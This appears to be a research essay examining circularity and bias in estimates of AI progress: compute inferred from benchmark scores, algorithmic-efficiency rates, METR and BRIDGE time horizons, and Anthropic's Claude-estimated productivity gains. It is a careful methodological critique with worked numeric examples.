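Suppose the model that scored 64 was trained with $10^{26}$ operations. The line predicts a score of 52 for that much compute, and the other 12 points came from better algorithms. Reaching 64 with the older algorithms would have taken $10^{27}$ operations, so the new ones reduced the compute needed by a factor of ten. The analyst's estimate is ten times too high because it counts this improvement as extra compute.

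If she adds the system to her data at $10^{27}$ operations, its point lies exactly on the line and the algorithmic gain appears to be zero. The fit also appears to improve. If the original data were four systems that each missed the line by 3 points, adding the new one would reduce the average miss to 2.4 points. At its true compute, the new system would have missed the original line by 12 points and raised the average to 4.8.

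The point would have fallen on the line whether the developer had used $10^{24}$ operations or $10^{28}$. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the point's position is not evidence that compute explains scores.

Other evidence about compute weakens the loop but may not remove it. If the analyst also has a correct hardware-based estimate of $10^{26}$ and gives it equal weight on a logarithmic scale, her combined estimate is $3.2 \times 10^{26}$, for which the line predicts a score of 58. The system now scores 6 points above the line, and her estimate of its algorithmic gain is a factor of 3.2, well below the true factor of 10.

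The same error could distort a trend in compute alone, which the exclusion rule doesn't mention. Suppose a developer uses $10^{26}$ operations every year while its algorithms become six times more efficient annually. An analyst who kept estimating its compute from a curve fitted to older systems would conclude that its compute use was growing sixfold each year, when it was flat. Refitting the curve to newer systems would reduce the error, if developers disclosed the compute used for enough of them.

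The slope in the example is realistic. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute above $10^{24}$ operations. Scores on MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark, rise by about 17 points, but the trend is much noisier. Newer systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones on both benchmarks.

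In the data behind that analysis, Epoch AI leaves the compute blank for many systems whose training compute is undisclosed, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This avoids the circularity but leaves out some of the strongest systems of the time. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 58% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1-405B.

The same data include a real case similar to the invented system. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, trained with an estimated $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 35% with about a tenth as much compute. If Google had kept that figure secret, an analyst using GPT-4 as the reference would have estimated Gemma's compute at about ten times its true value and found no algorithmic progress between the two. GPT-4's own compute is uncertain, with a 90% range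 of $8.2 \times 10^{24}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{25}$, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 21. The comparison is still not circular, because the estimate of GPT-4's compute doesn't depend on its benchmark scores.

### What holding out scores can test

Epoch AI's cross-validation does not protect against this circularity, because the held-out data are benchmark scores, whereas the uncertain quantity is training compute.

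Suppose the system in the example was tested on five benchmarks that all follow the same line, and its better algorithms add 12 points on each. Any four of the scores give an estimate of $10^{27}$ operations, which correctly predicts the fifth. The estimate passes this test even though it is ten times too high, because the better algorithms raise the fifth score by the same amount as the other four.

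Holding out scores tests whether the estimate depends on a few odd results. If contamination had raised one of the five scores to 76, for example, that benchmark alone would give $10^{28}$ operations, and the analyst would see that it disagreed with the other four. The test can't show that the estimate is independent of benchmark scores, because the analyst computes every version of it from them.

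A better test of accuracy is to take a system with known compute, estimate its compute from its scores alone, and compare the two figures. Owen's back-tests come close to this, though they predict scores from compute rather than compute from scores. On the invented line, his average error of 6 points would correspond to an error in compute of about a factor of 3. Even a good result would apply only to systems like those whose developers disclose their compute. If developers who don't disclose it have better algorithms, score-based estimates for their systems will be too high, and tests on systems with known compute won't reveal the error.

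### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, though some prefer "software progress" because it often includes better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho says that estimating it from existing AI systems requires each system's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. Training compute is often unknown, so an analyst who wants more data has a reason to infer it from benchmark scores.

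The estimate of six times a year quoted earlier comes from Ho and colleagues, who took each system's capability score, $C_m$, from their index and assumed that

$$C_m = k\ln F_m + b_m$$

where $F_m$ is the system's training compute. The slope $k$ is the gain in capability from more compute with the same methods, and $b_m$ is the quality of the system's algorithms and data.

To find $k$, they needed systems that differed in compute but not in methods. They used three families from Meta, called LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four systems in each, and the average slope was 0.168. They then calculated $b_m$ for systems at the frontier of capability, leaving out distilled systems, which learn from the outputs of another AI system. It rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with less compute by a factor of

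$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right)\approx 6$$

The uncertainty is large, mainly because the three families have different slopes. LLaMA 2's slope alone gives about 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1's gives about 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

If an analyst had estimated $F_m$ from scores, this calculation would return her assumption. Suppose she used reference systems with algorithmic quality $b_0$ and the same slope. She would estimate $\ln F_m$ as $(C_m-b_0)/k$, and the quality calculated for the new system would be

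$$b_m=C_m-k\left(\frac{C_m-b_0}{k}\right)=b_0$$

If an analyst infers a new system's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of reference systems, and then uses that compute to estimate the quality of its algorithms, she will get the quality of the reference systems' algorithms, however good the new ones are. If she did this for every frontier system with the same reference group, she would estimate progress at a factor of 1 a year, which means no progress. If the error removed only half of the yearly rise in quality, her estimate would fall from a factor of about 6 a year to 2.4.

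Ho and colleagues describe removing distilled systems, but they don't mention excluding compute estimates based on benchmark scores. Some of their data suggest that not every system's estimate was score-based. They report that GPT-5 matched Grok 4, an xAI system released about a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. Estimates from benchmark curves would have been similar for two equally capable systems, so at least one of the figures must rest largely on other evidence. Rerunning their public code using the database's estimation-method field would settle the question for the other frontier systems. If score-based estimates were included, the true rate of progress is probably higher than the published one, because frontier developers likely have better algorithms than those used for the systems in the reference group.

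How the analyst separates compute from algorithms matters a great deal even when nobody has used scores to estimate compute. Ho and colleagues tried several approaches:

| Approach | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slope from the three LLaMA families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Slope from all systems with compute estimates | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Direct comparison of similarly capable systems | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
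| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |

The second approach gives a low figure for a reason similar to the one in the invented example. Newer systems tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line to all of them counts some of the algorithmic gains as gains from compute. This raises the slope from 0.168 to 0.22, and less of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. The same thing happens even when compute is measured perfectly, and including systems whose compute was estimated from such a line would reinforce it.

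Direct comparison does not use the slope, but it can produce absurd results from small samples. An apparent fivefold improvement in the month between Grok 4 and GPT-5 implies a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, over a year. Ho and colleagues use this example to show how the method can mislead.

The regressions have other problems. In a 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated progress at about a factor of 3 a year, assuming that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Ho, in his Epoch AI essay, calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his work. His best guess is now a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says this might change from day to day.

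Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when one may be based on another. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates of how long it takes for the compute requirement to halve: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from a study of prices. Amodei presented his figure as a guess, and if he based it on published research, it adds little to that research. The price study is a better check because it used the falling price of open systems, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

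### Experiments with known compute

Researchers who train the systems themselves know exactly how much compute the training used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used training experiments of this kind to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 regression had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid one innovation at a time. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same validation loss, a measure of how badly a system predicts text it hasn't seen. A better way of rescaling signals inside the network reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a better training procedure by 1.67, and a better way of representing word order by 1.44. Several other changes made almost no difference.

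Multiplying the gains from each innovation, including the replacement of the older LSTM network with a Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern system directly with the LSTM, the gain was only a factor of 7.9. They suggest that removing a component from a modern system does more harm than its absence did in an older system, because the modern system's other parts were designed to work with it. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore exaggerate their combined effect.

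They then included published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor was about 76. The regression's was 22,000, about 290 times as large.

This does not mean that the regression was wrong by a factor of 290, because the experiments used tiny systems and some innovations give larger gains at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the reducible part of the loss fell with compute, in proportion to $F^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $F^{-0.093}$ for Transformers. An LSTM would therefore need about $10^{0.093/0.067}$, or 24, times more compute to get the same proportional reduction that a Transformer gets from a tenfold increase. The Transformer's measured advantage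 was a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

Extending these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The move to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7. The total differs from the regression's by a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, innovations they did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

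Those errors could be large. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, with the curves still matching at $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the regression's 22,000, but its low end is 45 times smaller. Ho, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, raises a similar objection to extrapolating from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. The experiments show that a few innovations whose value grows with scale could produce a large gain, but they don't confirm the regression's estimate.

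The gap is also not evidence that the regression is circular. Inferring compute from benchmark scores tends to hide algorithmic progress, which would make the regression's estimate too low, but the estimate is higher than the experimental reconstruction. Ho also notes that the 2024 paper used parameter counts and dataset sizes instead of compute estimates. The experiments are even weaker evidence about the later figure of 6 times a year, which comes from benchmark scores and includes more recent systems.

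An example from Gundlach and colleagues casts doubt on the idea of a single yearly rate of progress. In it, a series of Transformers trained with ever more compute improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series has a constant twofold advantage over standard Transformers, so its yearly progress relative to them is zero. Ho and colleagues' equation can't represent this difference because it uses the same slope for every system. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but had too little data to test it. A claim that developers need six times less compute each year is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the older method used for comparison and the scale.

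Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined network designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained each combination with a chosen amount of compute, up to $10^{19}$ operations, and tested it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They measured an improvement by how much compute the newer version needed to match the older version's score. This resembles Epoch AI's method of reading compute off a curve, but Patel and Han knew the compute on both sides of the comparison, so the difference measured progress.

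At the largest scale, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better network designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well below the product of the separate savings, about 44. Patel and Han consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their effects on scores may be independent, but the compute savings don't multiply, just as they didn't for Gundlach and colleagues.

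A rate of 3 times a year, as in the 2024 regression, would give a factor of 729 over the same six years. Patel and Han expect some of the difference to come from innovations that help more at larger scales, and they note that other benchmarks could give very different results. Their text collections were mostly selected from the same public web pages. They did not test synthetic data or text written by experts, so their figure omits some ways developers may have improved their training data.

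## Human task times inferred from AI performance

An analyst can infer how long a task takes people from AI scores, much as Epoch AI infers training compute. If only the strongest AI systems solve a task, it probably takes people a long time. A reliable method would be very useful, because hardly anyone has timed the tasks that challenge today's systems. However, the analyst could mistakenly treat horizons computed from the inferred times as evidence that those times were right.

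### Timed and estimated tasks at METR

Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's current suite have measured human times. The older suite had measured times for six of 14 such tasks, according to METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026), so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% as METR added long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of all 228 tasks with estimated times at 29%, or about 66 tasks.

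METR's estimates of human task times don't depend on how AI systems performed, so they don't make the evaluation circular, but some look wrong. The HCAST contributor who wrote *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* supplied a task with an easy version and a hard version. METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

Such errors matter more for estimates of recent progress than for the long-run trend. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) argues that they hardly affect the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Suppose METR's longest tasks really take half as long as it thinks, and its shortest tasks are right. The true factor is then 5,000, and the estimated long-run doubling time is only about 8% too short. But if the whole error arises between one hour and 12 hours, roughly the range through which leading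 systems advanced between February 2025 and February 2026, the estimated doubling time for that year is 28% too short. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the concern that a consistent error on long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Random errors also inflate the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times METR overestimated. An AI system that solves a task recorded as 16 hours long may have solved an 8-hour one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates this effect by adding artificial errors to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rise, and extrapolating back to task lengths without errors. This correction lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but it is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out anything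 from no reduction to a 60% reduction. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

The same note describes a mistake METR had just fixed. METR's fitting program had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and so lengthened the 50% horizons of strong AI systems. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%, without any change to the human task times. With those times again unchanged, leaving out the tasks METR has published lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done well on a few research engineering problems.

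Timing more human attempts would help, but it is expensive. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single 160-hour attempt would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would take the job. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14½ hours to eight or 20. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the enlarged suite is already nearly saturated, so the next tasks have to be even longer.

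### How BRIDGE works

Liu and colleagues designed BRIDGE to anchor an item response theory (IRT) scale to human time without collecting new human timings. They compiled a table of which AI systems had passed which tasks in METR's older 170-task suite and four other benchmarks: GDPval, SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues from GitHub), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and Cybench (security challenges in which the solver must find a hidden string). If METR had run a system on a task several times, Liu and colleagues counted a pass when at least half the attempts succeeded. About half of the table's cells had a result, and from these they estimated every task's difficulty and every AI system's ability on one scale.

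They then fitted a straight line relating the difficulties of METR's tasks to the logarithm of METR's human times ($R^2 = 0.81$). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the predicted human time by 2.26. They used this line to convert the difficulties of tasks on the other benchmarks into estimated human times.

The trend uses the most capable AI system released in each two-month period. A system has a 50% chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so entering its ability into the line as the difficulty gives its time horizon. The horizons doubled about every six months, and the best system's reached roughly two hours.

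An $R^2$ of 0.81 is high but still allows large errors on individual tasks. It leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 0.44 standard deviations of log time ($\sqrt{0.19}\approx0.44$). METR's tasks take from about a second to 16 hours or more. If one standard deviation were a factor of 20, for example, the typical error would be a factor of about 3.7. That is similar to the error in METR's own estimates, 80% of which fall within a factor of 4.

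### The argument by premises

Liu and colleagues say that they "independently reproduce" METR's exponential trend. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI capability grows exponentially over time, as earlier analyses suggest.
2. Exponential growth in capability means that ability on the IRT scale rises in a straight line.
3. Task difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.
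4. METR's 170 tasks confirm this and supply the slope and intercept of the line.
5. The same line holds for tasks on other benchmarks.
6. The abilities of successive leading systems, converted with this line, give time horizons that double about every six months.

This argument assumes exponential growth only as a reason to try a straight line. Liu and colleagues then tested the line on METR's tasks, where it could have failed. If how hard a task is for AI systems were unrelated to how long it takes people, $R^2$ would have been close to zero. The argument would be circular if read as a proof, because exponential growth is also its conclusion.

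Steady growth in ability is a real finding about the AI systems in the table. The ability estimates didn't use release dates, so they could have shown leading systems levelling off in 2024. The line that converts ability to hours would then have shown hours levelling off too, instead of growing exponentially. But the doubling time depends on the slope of that line, which comes from METR's human times.

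### The slope sets the doubling time

If each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by a factor $s$, and the ability of leading systems rises by $r$ units a year, the doubling time in months is

$$12\times\frac{\ln 2}{r\ln s}$$

With $s=2.26$, a doubling takes 0.85 units of ability. A six-month doubling time means two doublings a year, so ability must be rising by about 1.7 units a year. If METR's times had instead given a factor of 3 per unit, with every AI result unchanged, the same rise in ability would produce a doubling time of about 4.5 months. A factor of 1.8 would produce one of 8.3 months.

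METR's trend uses the same human times, so an error in them would affect both results. If METR's times are stretched so that every true factor of 10 appears as a factor of 18, horizons that really double every 7.5 months will appear to double every six months in both METR's analysis and BRIDGE's. The two would agree just as well as if the times were accurate, so their agreement is not evidence that METR's human times are right, even if Liu and colleagues add more benchmarks.

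The estimated doubling time also depends on which line is fitted. Liu and colleagues fitted the line that best predicts log time from difficulty, which is the right choice for estimating how long a particular task takes. Nguyen and Fithian's general recipe for anchoring instead predicts difficulty from human time, then inverts the curve to find a horizon. This fits the definition of a horizon better, since a horizon is the human time at which the success rate is 50%. When the correlation is imperfect, inverting the curve gives a steeper line, here by a factor of $1/0.81$. Each unit of difficulty would then multiply human time by 2.74, and the doubling time would fall from 6 months to 4.9 with no change in the data.

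### How much of the data is new

BRIDGE also uses METR's runs for 14 AI systems, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. For eight of the 14, BRIDGE has no other results, so the early part of its trend mostly reanalyses METR's data.

Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests that such a reanalysis should look like the original. They fitted an IRT scale to METR's newer data and rescaled the abilities with a straight line. The results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to those than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizon estimates were. They suspect that METR's straight-line method has been measuring something like IRT ability. If so, a method that converts IRT ability to hours with a straight line will reproduce METR's plot whenever it uses METR's runs.

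The later part of the trend is more informative. None of the systems released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet has METR runs in the table, so BRIDGE estimates their abilities from other benchmarks, which it links to METR's tasks through a few shared systems. Of the 14 systems METR ran, six also have SWE-bench results, only GPT-4o has Cybench results, and none has GDPval or MLE-bench results.

In BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues estimate a horizon of around two hours for Claude Opus 4.5, their top system. METR's estimates are higher, at 4 hours 49 minutes on its older suite (95% interval starting at 1 hour 50 minutes) and 5 hours 20 minutes on its newer one (interval starting at 2 hours 50 minutes). Different agent software and settings could explain some of the gap, and so could the choice of line, because the flatter line pulls estimates for the most capable systems towards the average. For example, if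 the average METR task took ten minutes, the steeper line would raise a two-hour horizon to about 3.6 hours.

The six-month doubling time is close to the 196 days that METR finds for the whole series since 2019, but well above the 131 days it finds since 2023 with its newer tasks.

### Applying the line to a new benchmark

BRIDGE's estimated horizon at 50% success depends only on an AI system's ability and the line fitted to METR's tasks. The calculation doesn't use the real human times on a new benchmark, so those times can't contradict the estimate.

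Inferring human task times from AI performance can make tasks that AI systems are bad at look longer than they are. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an AI system has to read a screen and click on things, than for software tasks, partly because AI systems see poorly. A system with a two-hour software horizon might therefore pass visual tasks half the time only if they take a person between 1.2 and 3 minutes. With the system's ability already fixed by software benchmarks, BRIDGE would estimate that these tasks take people two hours. The system's estimated horizon would then be two hours in both areas, which would hide its weakness at visual computer use.

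Liu and colleagues report that leading systems reach 50% success on tasks estimated to take humans 1.4 to 2.5 hours on METR, SWE-bench, MLE-bench and GDPval. Most of this agreement comes from using the same line to relate human time to AI success on all four benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that the time horizon is similar across four kinds of work. There is some reason to doubt the line for GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

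Even on software, the line is least informative for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that AI difficulty barely changes with human time. BRIDGE's estimates for both SWE-bench Verified and GDPval centre on 4 to 15 minutes, well inside this range.

### Checks against outside times

Liu and colleagues compared some of their estimates with human estimates of task times from outside METR. In SWE-bench Verified, people used their judgement to assign each task to one of four time categories. Kwa and colleagues used the same judgements to check METR's original trend. The judgements are not measured times, but they don't depend on AI results, so the comparison could have exposed a bad estimator.

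BRIDGE's median estimates rose from each category to the next, and it matched the categories better than the alternatives that Liu and colleagues tried. This is a modest success, because the alternatives were weak. A method based on simple success rates put 39% of tasks in the right category and Gemini 3 Pro put 36%, while choosing "15 minutes to 1 hour" every time would have been right for 52%. BRIDGE's times also seem too short overall. Its estimates centre below 15 minutes, but the annotators put 61% of the issues at 15 minutes or more. One possible reason is that AI systems are better at fixing GitHub issues than at METR's tasks of the same length, in which case the line would underestimate how long the issues take people.

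Cybench's tasks come from public security competitions and have recorded times for the first competitors to solve them. BRIDGE's estimates accounted for 45% of the variation in these times, and 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The AI runs that produced the estimates contain no information about the competitors' times, so this is the best evidence that the line predicts human task times outside METR's suite.

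BRIDGE got the typical Cybench task time right without seeing any Cybench times, which is impressive, but its $R^2$ of 0.45 indicates only a moderate ability to tell longer challenges from shorter ones. Having 92.3% of its estimates within a factor of 2 is mostly evidence that it got the typical time right, since giving every task that same time would have put about 81% of them in that range. This calculation assumes that the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. The 92.3% then implies that the errors had a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.5, and the $R^2$ implies that the recorded times had a standard deviation of no more than about a factor of 1.7.

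Liu and colleagues also kept only the Cybench tasks that at least one AI system had solved. This was reasonable because if every system fails a task, the data give only a minimum for its difficulty. But the excluded tasks are likely to be among the longest, so the check gives no information about tasks too hard for current systems.

### Asking an AI system for the time

Liu and colleagues' other estimators were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, whose prompts included some reference times. On SWE-bench, both models' estimates differed too little between short and long tasks. Gemini correctly categorized none of the 194 issues under 15 minutes and none of the three over four hours, but 57% of those from 15 minutes to an hour and 74% of those from one to four hours. The SWE-bench prompt included an instruction to lean towards higher estimates when unsure, which may explain some of the errors on short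 issues. On Cybench, both models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but overestimated their times.

If an AI system's guesses compressed the range of human task times, turning every true factor of 16 into a factor of 4, horizons would appear to grow half as fast on a logarithmic scale, and a true doubling time of six months would look like a year. The post *WeirdML time horizons* used AI estimates of human task times to compute horizons for another benchmark. It recommends taking the results "with a large grain of salt" because nobody knows how long people take on those tasks.

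### Removing results at random

Liu and colleagues' robustness test checks their estimator's self-consistency. They randomly deleted between 10% and 70% of the results in their table, refitted the scale, and compared the new difficulty estimates with the old ones. The rank correlation was above 0.97 with half the results deleted and 0.94 with 70% deleted.

This is useful to know because the table was only half full, but the test does not use human times. Shuffling METR's times among the tasks would have made the estimates of human time worthless but left the correlations exactly the same, so the test would not have detected the problem.

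A rank correlation also doesn't measure the spacing between tasks. If the refit had moved hard tasks further apart and easy tasks closer together without changing their order, the correlation would have been 1, but the slope and the doubling time could have changed. The deletions were also random, while the real gaps follow a pattern, since the newer systems have no METR results. Removing all the SWE-bench results for the six systems that METR also ran would be a harder test, because the scale for newer systems depends on those results.

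### What would test the claim

A useful test would be to estimate task difficulties with one set of AI systems and horizons with another. At present, when a system passes a task by luck, the pass raises the system's estimated ability and lowers the task's estimated difficulty in the same fit. Using separate groups would stop a system's luck from affecting the scale used to measure it. Splitting the systems by date would be especially informative, because it would show whether the same tasks are hard for systems from 2024 and 2026. No split would remove the effect of a weakness that all AI systems share, such as poor vision.

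Someone has to time people to catch that kind of error. Liu and colleagues could publish estimates for some long tasks that nobody has timed, and then pay experts to do them. Suppose the true slope above one hour were 3 per unit instead of 2.26. Tasks that BRIDGE put at 20 hours would then take people about 57 hours. Ten tasks should be enough to reveal a gap that large, even though single attempts are noisy. At $50 an hour, four 20-hour attempts at each of ten tasks would cost $40,000, or more if the tasks took longer. The result would be informative either way, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship stays linear for tasks beyond the current range.

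A simpler test needs no new data. METR's older suite has six long tasks with measured times. Liu and colleagues could fit the line to tasks under eight hours and see how well it predicts those six. Six tasks are too few to establish the slope, but they could reveal a large error.

### The ECI's check against METR

Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison for the capability index behind the ECI, which they had fitted without using the length of any task. They chose about 60% of the AI systems in METR's data at random, fitted a line from capability, $C_m$, to the logarithm of METR's horizon, and used the other 40% for validation. They report an $R^2$ of 0.85 and the conversion

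$$\text{horizon in minutes}=\exp(3.69\,C_m-4.58)$$

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, comes out at about three hours.

The 0.85 and BRIDGE's 0.81 measure different things. BRIDGE's figure compares tasks, relating their difficulty for AI systems to the time people take. Ho and colleagues' figure compares AI systems, relating their performance on other benchmarks to their horizons on METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues also held out some systems when fitting, whereas Liu and colleagues used all of METR's tasks to fit their line.

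Ho and colleagues' check could have failed, and for some benchmarks it did. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median $R^2$ was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified, $R^2$ was negative, so predicting the average horizon for every system would have been more accurate. This is a concern for BRIDGE, which relies heavily on SWE-bench to place newer systems on METR's scale. However, BRIDGE uses results on single tasks, which contain more information than an overall score.

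An $R^2$ of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because capability and horizons have both risen steadily. Release date alone would predict METR's horizons quite well, and Ho and colleagues don't report how much the index improves on that prediction. A fairer test would compare systems released in the same few months. Epoch AI now includes METR's horizons in the ECI, so anyone repeating the check today would first have to remove them.

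The conversion to hours depends on METR's human times, as BRIDGE's does. If all of those times were three times too long, only the intercept of 4.58 would change, and $R^2$ would stay at 0.85. With the fitted slope of 3.69, the index's growth of 0.55 units a year gives a doubling time of about four months. BRIDGE gets six months from the same source of human times, so sharing that source doesn't guarantee agreement. The ECI also ranks Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, while BRIDGE ranks them the other way round, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different mix of benchmarks.

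## AI systems that estimate the inputs of their own evaluation

When Liu and colleagues asked AI systems to estimate how long tasks take people, the estimates covered too narrow a range. Anthropic has based much larger studies on estimates of this kind. Its AI system, Claude, supplies the estimates, and the studies assess Claude's own usefulness. If Claude overestimates how long a job would take a person, it will seem to have saved more time than it did.

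The main example is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimated how long the work took with its help and how long it would have taken a professional without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude reduced that by about 80%. Anthropic then calculated that today's AI systems could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years, which would double its average rate since 2019.

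### Where Claude supplies the numbers

Claude provides three of the inputs to the 1.8% figure:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Hours a professional would need without AI | Claude, from the conversation |
| Minutes the user spent with AI | Claude, from the conversation |
| Share of working time that each occupation spends on each task | Claude, from a list of tasks |
| Employment and wages in each occupation | US government statistics |
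| Time until the whole economy uses AI | Assumption: ten years |
| Gain on tasks that don't appear in the conversations | Assumption: zero |

The tasks come from O*NET, a US catalogue of what people do in each occupation. For programmers, Claude estimated that writing and maintaining code takes up 23% of working time and that analysing and rewriting programs takes up 15%. Anthropic combined the inputs roughly as follows:

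$$\text{yearly gain}\approx\frac{1}{10}\sum_{o} w_o\sum_{j}s_{oj}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{T_j^{\text{without}}}{T_j^{\text{with}}}\right)$$

Here $w_o$ is occupation $o$'s share of all US wages, $s_{oj}$ is the share of its working time spent on task $j$, and the two $T$s are the times the task takes without and with AI. Only $w_o$ comes from measurements made outside Anthropic.

An 80% saving means that the work would take five times as long without AI, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. Ten years at 1.8% adds up to about 0.18, which is what one would get if tasks with an 80% saving made up about 11% of the country's working time, weighted by wages. If Claude's estimate of that share were double the true share, the correct figure would be 0.9% a year. If instead its estimates of the time without AI were double the true times, the true saving would be 60% and the figure would be about 1.0%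 a year.

Claude also can't see what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic's prompt told Claude to allow for some work outside the conversation, but Claude had to guess the amount. If a lawyer asked for a draft contract, Claude's estimate would be the same whether the lawyer then spent an hour correcting it in a word processor or sent it straight to the client. The study is therefore circular on how much work AI leaves for people to finish, because it relies on Claude's own guess about that work.

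Randomised trials can include the finishing work, because researchers can time the whole job. Anthropic lists trials that found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and others in which AI made people slower. With a 40% saving on every task and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 0.6% a year instead of 1.8%. With a 14% saving, it gives 0.2%. Anthropic suggests that the trials found smaller savings because they counted the finishing work or because they tested older AI systems. Either could be true, and we can't tell from Claude's estimates which matters more.

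None of this shows that 1.8% is too high. Anthropic assumed no gain on tasks missing from its sample and no improvement in AI over the decade, and both assumptions lower the figure. Anthropic presents the calculation as an exercise, not a forecast.

### Agreement between prompts

In the first of two checks on Claude's time estimates, Anthropic reworded the question. One version asked about an "employee with appropriate skills" and another about a human worker "competent in the relevant field". Claude estimated times for 1,800 conversations with each wording. The logarithms of the estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93.

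This is a self-consistency check, like Liu and colleagues' random deletions. It shows that small changes of wording don't change the estimates much, but it can't detect errors that come from Claude's assumptions about work, which are the same for every prompt. If Claude estimates that writing a lesson plan takes three hours when teachers do it in one, it will probably make the same error under both wordings, and the correlation will be just as high.

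The correlation doesn't even show that two prompts give similar times, so readers need the average under each wording to know how much the wording affects the 90-minute average.

### Tickets with tracked times

Anthropic's second check used tickets, which are written requests for a fix or a new feature, from open-source software projects. The developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and then recorded how long it did take. On 1,000 of these tickets, Anthropic compared both the developers' estimates and Claude's with the recorded times:

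| Estimator | Rank correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The recorded times don't depend on Claude's beliefs, so this check could have shown that Claude's estimates were wrong. The check may not be fully independent, though, because the projects are open-source and Claude may have seen some of the tickets and their recorded times in training.

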